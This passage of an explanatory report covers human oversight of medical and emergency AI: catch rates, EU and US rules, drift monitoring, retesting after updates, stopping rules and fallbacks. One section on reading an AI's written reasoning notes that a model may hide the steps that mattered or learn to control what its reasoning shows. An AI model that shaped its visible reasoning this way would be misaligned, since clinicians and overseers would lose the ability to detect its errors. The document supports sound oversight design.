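The error rate was higher in the silent trial than on past cases, perhaps because live questions leave out more information, so the silent trial's 4% is the one to use. With the doctors' catch rate and false override rate, the residual-error formula predicts severe errors in

(0.04 × 0.40) + (0.96 × 0.01) = 2.6%

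of plans. The haematologists stopped 2.7% in the pilot, which fits. If they had stopped 8%, the hospital would have had to find out why before going further. The tool's own errors might have been harder to catch than the planted ones, for example.

The randomised trial tests the claim directly. The difference in serious harm is two percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 3.8 after allowing for patients who share a doctor. The benefit is probably real, but it could be very small.

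This document should make it easy for a critic to find its weaknesses. For example, four spoiled answers in 400 are compatible with a false override rate of up to 2.5%, which would raise the predicted rate of severe errors to 4.0%, no better than the tool alone. The pilot is too small to rule this out, because 8 plans in 300 could reflect a true rate of up to about 5%. Even with no deaths due to the tool among 2,000 patients, the true rate could be as high as 1.5 in 1,000. The hospital should ask someone who had no part in developing or buying the tool to read the document and find its weakest step.

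The approval also applies only to the comparator in the second row, so a hospital where a haematologist answers the same afternoon can't rely on it.

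## Legal requirements, monitoring after release and rules for stopping

A hospital that has measured how often its doctors catch an AI's errors has done more than the law requires. European and US rules require various tests and documents, and several call for human oversight. But as of December 2026, none of the main rules sets a minimum catch rate or requires anyone to measure the actual rate.

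### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that sells the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The provider must also help the overseer stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, a hospital or agency that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

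Under the EU AI Act, a system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, and point 5(d) covers AI that evaluates emergency calls, dispatches ambulances, fire crews or police, decides which calls they answer first, or sorts emergency patients by urgency. Annex I lists product laws, including those on medical devices. An AI medical device is high-risk only if device law requires an outside body to assess it, and a general chatbot that nobody markets for medical use is usually not a medical device. *Balancing Innovation and Control* (Bignami, Russo and colleagues, 2025) is therefore too broad when it describes medical AI in general as high-risk.

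The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply to the uses listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027 and to products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028.

Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private hospital could therefore keep using an old triage system indefinitely. Vendors also have a reason to delay major safety improvements, because these would end the exemption.

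The same amendments weakened two duties that affect reviewers. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to support staff in learning about it, without guaranteeing any level of knowledge. The European Commission can also limit several of the Act's requirements for medical devices, including human oversight, where device law gives equivalent protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which requirements.

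The Act mainly requires evidence about the system. The provider must test it against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, document the results, and state its accuracy in the instructions. After release, the provider must collect and analyse data on how it performs. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that overseers can notice problems, but it doesn't require anyone to test whether they do, so a provider might argue that a clear screen and a stop button are enough to comply.

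Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding forms of effective oversight, which show how much Article 14 leaves unspecified. In the first, the human can take over when the AI fails. In the second, the human detects the AI's errors, and in the third, the two together outperform either alone. A stop button provides only the first. Testing the second requires measuring the share of the AI's errors that the human catches, and testing the third also requires a comparison with the human and the AI working separately.

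Cost is a weak reason to leave out such a test. Reviewing 96 planted errors and 96 correct outputs at three minutes each would take reviewers less than ten hours in total. By comparison, Bignami and colleagues cite an estimate that complying with the Act could cost up to €29,277 a year for each AI system.

### US rules on decision-support software

In the US, a law of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. The software must meet four conditions:

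1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
3. It gives recommendations to health professionals, rather than to patients.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. Previously, the FDA expected software to offer a list of options. It now does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. Software for urgent decisions still counts as a device if the clinician would have no time to review the basis for its recommendations.

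A developer whose software meets all four conditions can sell it without showing the FDA any evidence. The guidance recommends that the developer explain in plain language what data the software uses, how it works, how well it did in testing and what its limits are. This information is useful, but under the fourth condition, a doctor who can read the software's reasons counts as able to judge them. The family doctor with a question about a blood count could read the chatbot's reasons, but had asked because they lacked the knowledge to judge the answer. In the dermatology experiment described earlier, a fluent explanation made wrong answers more persuasive. Software can therefore avoid device regulation because a doctor can review it, even if nobody has tested whether that review catches errors.

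Software that does count as a device usually needs evidence that it is as safe and effective as a similar device already on sale. Developers can often provide this without a trial in patients, and most AI devices cleared so far were cleared without one. For some software that marks suspicious areas on scans, the FDA expects a study of how well clinicians read scans with and without it. This study is the closest US device rules come to testing oversight, but it measures the clinicians' overall accuracy, which could rise even if they accept nearly all of the software's mistakes.

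The FDA can also approve updates in advance through a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what risks each could bring. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application if the test results meet the limits in the plan. Setting limits before seeing the results is good practice, and hospitals could do the same. However, a plan need not include a new test of the reviewers. An update that makes the AI slightly more accurate and much more persuasive could pass every technical test while doctors catch fewer of its errors.

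### US federal emergency agencies

Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House Office of Management and Budget in April 2025, governs how federal agencies use AI. It defines AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. AI used for safety-critical functions in emergency services is presumed to be high-impact. Agencies had until April 2026 to meet the memorandum's minimum requirements for high-impact AI, and must stop using any system that doesn't meet them unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

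An agency must test the AI in conditions that reflect the real task before using it, assess its likely effects, and monitor it once it is in use. It must also train and assess the people who operate the AI, and provide a fail-safe where practicable. The duty to assess operators comes closer to a planted-error test than anything in Article 14. An agency could meet this duty with such a test, but a training course with a quiz would probably also be enough.

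The memorandum binds the Federal Emergency Management Agency but not state or local services, so it would not have covered the damage maps that the State of Florida used after Hurricanes Debby and Helene.

### Who is watching after launch?

There is some evidence that hospitals pay less attention to oversight once a system is running. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch.

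Yesil concludes that oversight vanishes when the software goes live, but the review cannot show this, because some of the hospitals may have had oversight arrangements that the studies did not report. There were also only twelve studies. If they were a random sample, up to 22% of such studies could still report formal oversight. Even so, researchers evidently do not routinely describe ongoing oversight.

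Hospitals that want to monitor their AI have had little guidance. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a review of 39 sources, found only one guideline, which contained little advice on what measures or statistical methods to use. A third of the sources were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations.

*Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) calls it an "accountability vacuum" when nobody has a clear, working responsibility for monitoring and correcting a clinical AI. A vendor may expect the hospital to report problems while the hospital assumes that the vendor is looking for them. The approval document should therefore name one person who receives the monitoring results and can act on them. The doctor who reviews individual answers is poorly placed to do this, because someone who sees a few cases a week would hardly notice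 a rise in errors from 4% to 8%.

### What to record, and how to find out what was true

The first step is to log every case. The log should record the information the AI received, the model version and instructions it ran on, its answer, whether the case went to a reviewer, how long the reviewer spent and what they decided. Without the version, nobody can tell whether a rise in errors followed an update. Review time matters because a reviewer who spends 20 seconds on cases that need three minutes is probably not checking them.

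*Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2026) recommends a standard format for such logs, based on an existing protocol called MedLog. It also warns that detailed logs contain sensitive information, so a hospital needs rules on who may read them and what to tell patients.

The log records the AI's output and the reviewer's decision, but not which was correct. To find out, the hospital can have specialists audit a random sample of cases and follow every patient for a fixed period, such as 90 days, to look for deaths, emergency admissions and late diagnoses. The follow-up should include patients who went to another hospital, because those harmed by bad advice may well be among them. A disaster agency can do a similar check by surveying randomly chosen buildings on the ground.

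Cases in which the AI and the clinician disagree are easy to find and often informative. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps*, which presents a checklist for British hospitals, draws on a study of such disagreements during the rollout of a fracture-detection AI. But reviewing disagreements can't reveal a fracture that both the AI and the clinician missed, so it can't replace the random audit.

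Outcomes can take months to arrive, but some problems show up sooner in the log. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, includes missing data and override rates among the things to track. A sudden increase in missing test results may mean a connection to the laboratory has failed. Override rates are harder to interpret. If reviewers used to change 8% of answers and now change 4%, the AI may have improved or the reviewers may be checking less carefully. Another planted-error test would show whether reviewers still catch mistakes as often as before.

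### Detecting drift

Drift is a change in a system's performance over time, for example because patients, equipment or medical practice have changed. It is hard to detect in monthly figures because they also vary by chance.

The hypothetical tool from the safety case made severe errors in 4% of its answers to live questions. If specialists audit 200 answers a month, they should find about eight severe errors. The hospital has to decide how many severe errors would be a warning, and the table shows two possible thresholds.

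| Severe errors that raise the alarm | Chance of a false alarm in a month, if the rate is still 4% | Chance of an alarm in a month, if the rate has doubled to 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 13 or more | 6% | 82% |
| 17 or more | 0.3% | 43% |

The lower threshold would probably detect a doubled error rate within a month, but cause a false alarm about once every 17 months. This is acceptable if the alarm only starts an investigation. The higher threshold almost never gives a false alarm, so an alarm from it could justify returning immediately to full specialist review, but it would take more than two months on average to detect the doubling.

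The hospital should compare each month's rate with the rate at approval. If it compares each month only with the one before, the rate could double over a year without any monthly change looking unusual. It should also track important groups of patients separately.

### Testing again after an update

A hospital that buys access to a language model over the internet may not know when the model changes. Kellogg and colleagues point out that vendors don't always announce updates, and recommend keeping a set of example inputs for every task. A hospital could run these examples every week and look for changes in the answers. Language models often word the same answer differently, so the hospital first needs to know how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. The differences that matter are in the drug, dose, test or diagnosis.

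When an update arrives, the hospital should run the old and new versions on the same cases and examine the errors one by one. Suppose the old version makes severe errors in 20 of 500 cases and the new one in 15. If they share eight of these errors, the new version has corrected 12 and introduced seven. Two equally good versions would differ by at least this much about 36% of the time, so the improvement could easily be due to chance. The seven new errors also matter because doctors may have learned where the old version was weak and won't expect mistakes elsewhere.

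If the new version passes, it can run silently beside the old one for a few weeks before doctors see its answers. The doctors should then take another planted-error test. All this is possible only if the old version is still available, so a hospital should ask for a contract that requires notice of updates and lets it keep the old version until testing is complete.

### Monitoring abilities instead of single tasks

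A large hospital may use one language model for dozens of tasks. Monitoring each task separately takes a lot of work and can miss problems that affect several tasks at once. Kellogg and colleagues propose capability-based monitoring, which groups tasks by the ability they depend on. Their preliminary list has ten abilities, including summarising, translating, extracting information and clinical reasoning.

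They imagine a hospital that uses a model to summarise hospital stays, write notes from recorded consultations and prepare instructions for patients going home. Reviewers occasionally find missing information, but too rarely in any one task to attract attention. When the hospital combines the findings from all three tasks, it sees that the model leaves things out when its input exceeds a certain length. Shortening the input then fixes the problem in all three tasks.

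Combining results from the three tasks makes it easier to distinguish a real increase in omissions from chance. Suppose omissions normally affect 2% of outputs and the hospital checks 200 outputs from each task every month, so it expects four omissions per task. If the true rate hasn't changed, the chance of finding eight or more in any one task is about 5%. The chance of finding 24 or more across all three, when 12 are expected, is less than 0.2%.

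Combining tasks can also hide a problem. If one task has 12 omissions and the other two still have four each, the total is 20. A total of 20 or more would occur by chance about 2% of the time, but 12 or more in a single task would occur less than 0.1% of the time. A hospital should therefore check both the separate and the combined figures, which takes almost no extra work once it has collected them. It also shouldn't treat all omissions alike, since a missing drug allergy is far more dangerous than a missing appointment time.

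Kellogg and colleagues justify their approach partly by a difference between language models and older medical AI. Developers trained older models, such as those that predict sepsis, on data from patients at particular hospitals, so the models' performance was bound to decline as patients changed. A language model isn't trained on one such group, and its performance depends more on its instructions, the form of its input and whether its knowledge is up to date. This distinction seems right, but hospitals still can't assume that a language model will perform equally well when their patients change. Kellogg and colleagues accept that its behaviour may differ unpredictably between populations.

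To reduce the work, Kellogg and colleagues suggest that automated measures and AI judges screen the outputs and that people examine the flagged ones. They also recommend periodic human rechecks, which should include outputs that the judges passed, because AI checkers can make the same mistakes as the model. They think simple sampling with manual review may be enough for a small hospital. They also want separate monitoring for the most dangerous uses, such as AI that recommends treatment without a human reviewer.

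Kellogg and colleagues propose capability-based monitoring but present no data on whether it finds faults sooner. A hospital with good logs could test this on past records by checking when each method would have detected a known fault.

### Reading the AI's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another AI can read it for signs of trouble. This kind of monitoring is fragile because a model may reach its answer without writing out the steps that mattered, or may learn to control what its reasoning shows.

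Reading an AI's reasoning is worthwhile because it may reveal a misread test result. But reasoning that looks sound is weak evidence that the answer is right, and a checker that relies on that reasoning may become less useful after the AI is updated. Random audits and tracking of patient outcomes don't have this problem because they check the answer directly.

### A rule for stopping

Monitoring protects patients only if someone acts on the results. People who have spent a year introducing a system will be tempted to explain away the first few harms, so the hospital should decide in advance how many harms would make it stop using the system.

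The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War, is such a rule. It lets the hospital check the evidence after every case. Checking repeatedly with an ordinary significance test would make a false alarm more likely.

The hospital first chooses two rates. Suppose it considers severe harm in 0.1% of cases acceptable and 0.3% unacceptable. It also accepts a 5% risk of stopping a system whose true rate is 0.1%, and a 5% risk of clearing one whose true rate is 0.3%. After n cases with k severe harms, it calculates how much more likely this result would be at the unacceptable rate than at the acceptable one:

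ratio = (0.003/0.001)^k × (0.997/0.999)^(n − k)

Each harm multiplies the ratio by 3, and each case without harm reduces it by about 0.2%. The hospital stops the system if the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05, or 19, and clears it if the ratio falls to 1/19. Otherwise it keeps monitoring. The table shows what this means in practice.

| Severe harms so far | Stop if the latest occurred within the first | Clear if there are no more by case |
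|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1,470 |
| 1 | – | 2,019 |
| 2 | – | 2,568 |
| 3 | 178 cases | 3,117 |
| 4 | 727 cases | 3,667 |
| 5 | 1,276 cases | 4,216 |

The system is therefore stopped if three harms occur within about the first 175 cases, and cleared after 1,470 cases without harm. Each harm adds about 550 cases to the number needed to clear it.

Two harms can never stop the system under this rule, even if they happen to the first two patients, because they raise the ratio only to 9. No hospital should wait for a third patient to be harmed in that situation. The test therefore needs a second rule that a clinician investigates every severe harm at once and can suspend the system if the cause is likely to recur. For example, if the AI confused two drugs with similar names, the clinician could tell without statistics that it might do so again.

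The test can also be slow. If the true rate of severe harm is 0.3%, the test takes about 2,000 cases on average to stop the system, and about six patients will have suffered severe harm by then. A hospital that finds this unacceptable can tolerate a higher risk of false alarms, or keep full specialist review in place until the system passes the test.

Delayed outcomes make this worse. A service giving 400 answers a day would reach 2,000 cases in five days. If severe harms take 30 days to appear, it would give 12,000 answers before the first day's results were complete, and 36 patients could suffer severe harm at the unacceptable rate. The service should therefore start with a small number of patients a day and expand only after the first results arrive.

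In the test, the hospital should count only severe harms to which the AI's advice contributed, because some patients will become seriously ill whatever it advises. People outside the project should judge whether the advice contributed, and an unclear case should count as a harm until they have decided. If they recognise only 70% of harms, the hospital needs about 2,100 cases without a recognised harm to clear the system, instead of 1,470.

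Monitoring is still needed after the system is cleared, because the next update could change the rate. The hospital can restart the test from zero, but each restart brings another risk of a false alarm. Over ten rounds, a system that stays at the acceptable rate has up to about a 40% chance of being stopped at least once. This is tolerable if stopping means returning to full review while someone investigates, but much less so if it means leaving patients without advice.

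### Something to fall back on

A hospital can only stop an AI if someone else can do the work. If a haematologist needs ten minutes to answer a question, replacing a service that gives 400 answers a day would take about 67 hours of haematologists' time daily. A hospital that doesn't have those hours will be under great pressure to keep a failing system running, even if its stopping rule requires shutting it down.

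The fallback doesn't have to provide the same service as the AI. The hospital could send the most urgent tenth of the questions to a haematologist, which would take about seven hours a day, and let the others wait or have family doctors use a written guideline. It should decide beforehand which questions are urgent and make sure staff can sort them without the AI. Going back to the previous version of the model may be quicker, but it only helps if that version doesn't have the same fault. Switching to another company's model carries a risk, because nobody at the hospital will have tested it with these patients and reviewers.

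Staff also need to remember how to do the work. Kellogg and colleagues recommend that professionals regularly practise important tasks without AI, using simulations where possible, partly because losing those skills would make it hard to stop using a failing system. As the colonoscopy studies showed, there is limited evidence that such practice preserves skill, but practising at least lets a hospital find out whether its fallback works.

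The best way to test whether staff can work without the AI is to switch it off. A hospital could do this for one morning every three months, with extra specialists on duty, and measure how long urgent questions wait and how many severe errors staff make. An emergency service could run part of an exercise with paper triage cards and no damage map. If urgent questions wait three days during a planned test, the hospital needs to hire more people or use the AI for fewer patients before a real shutdown.
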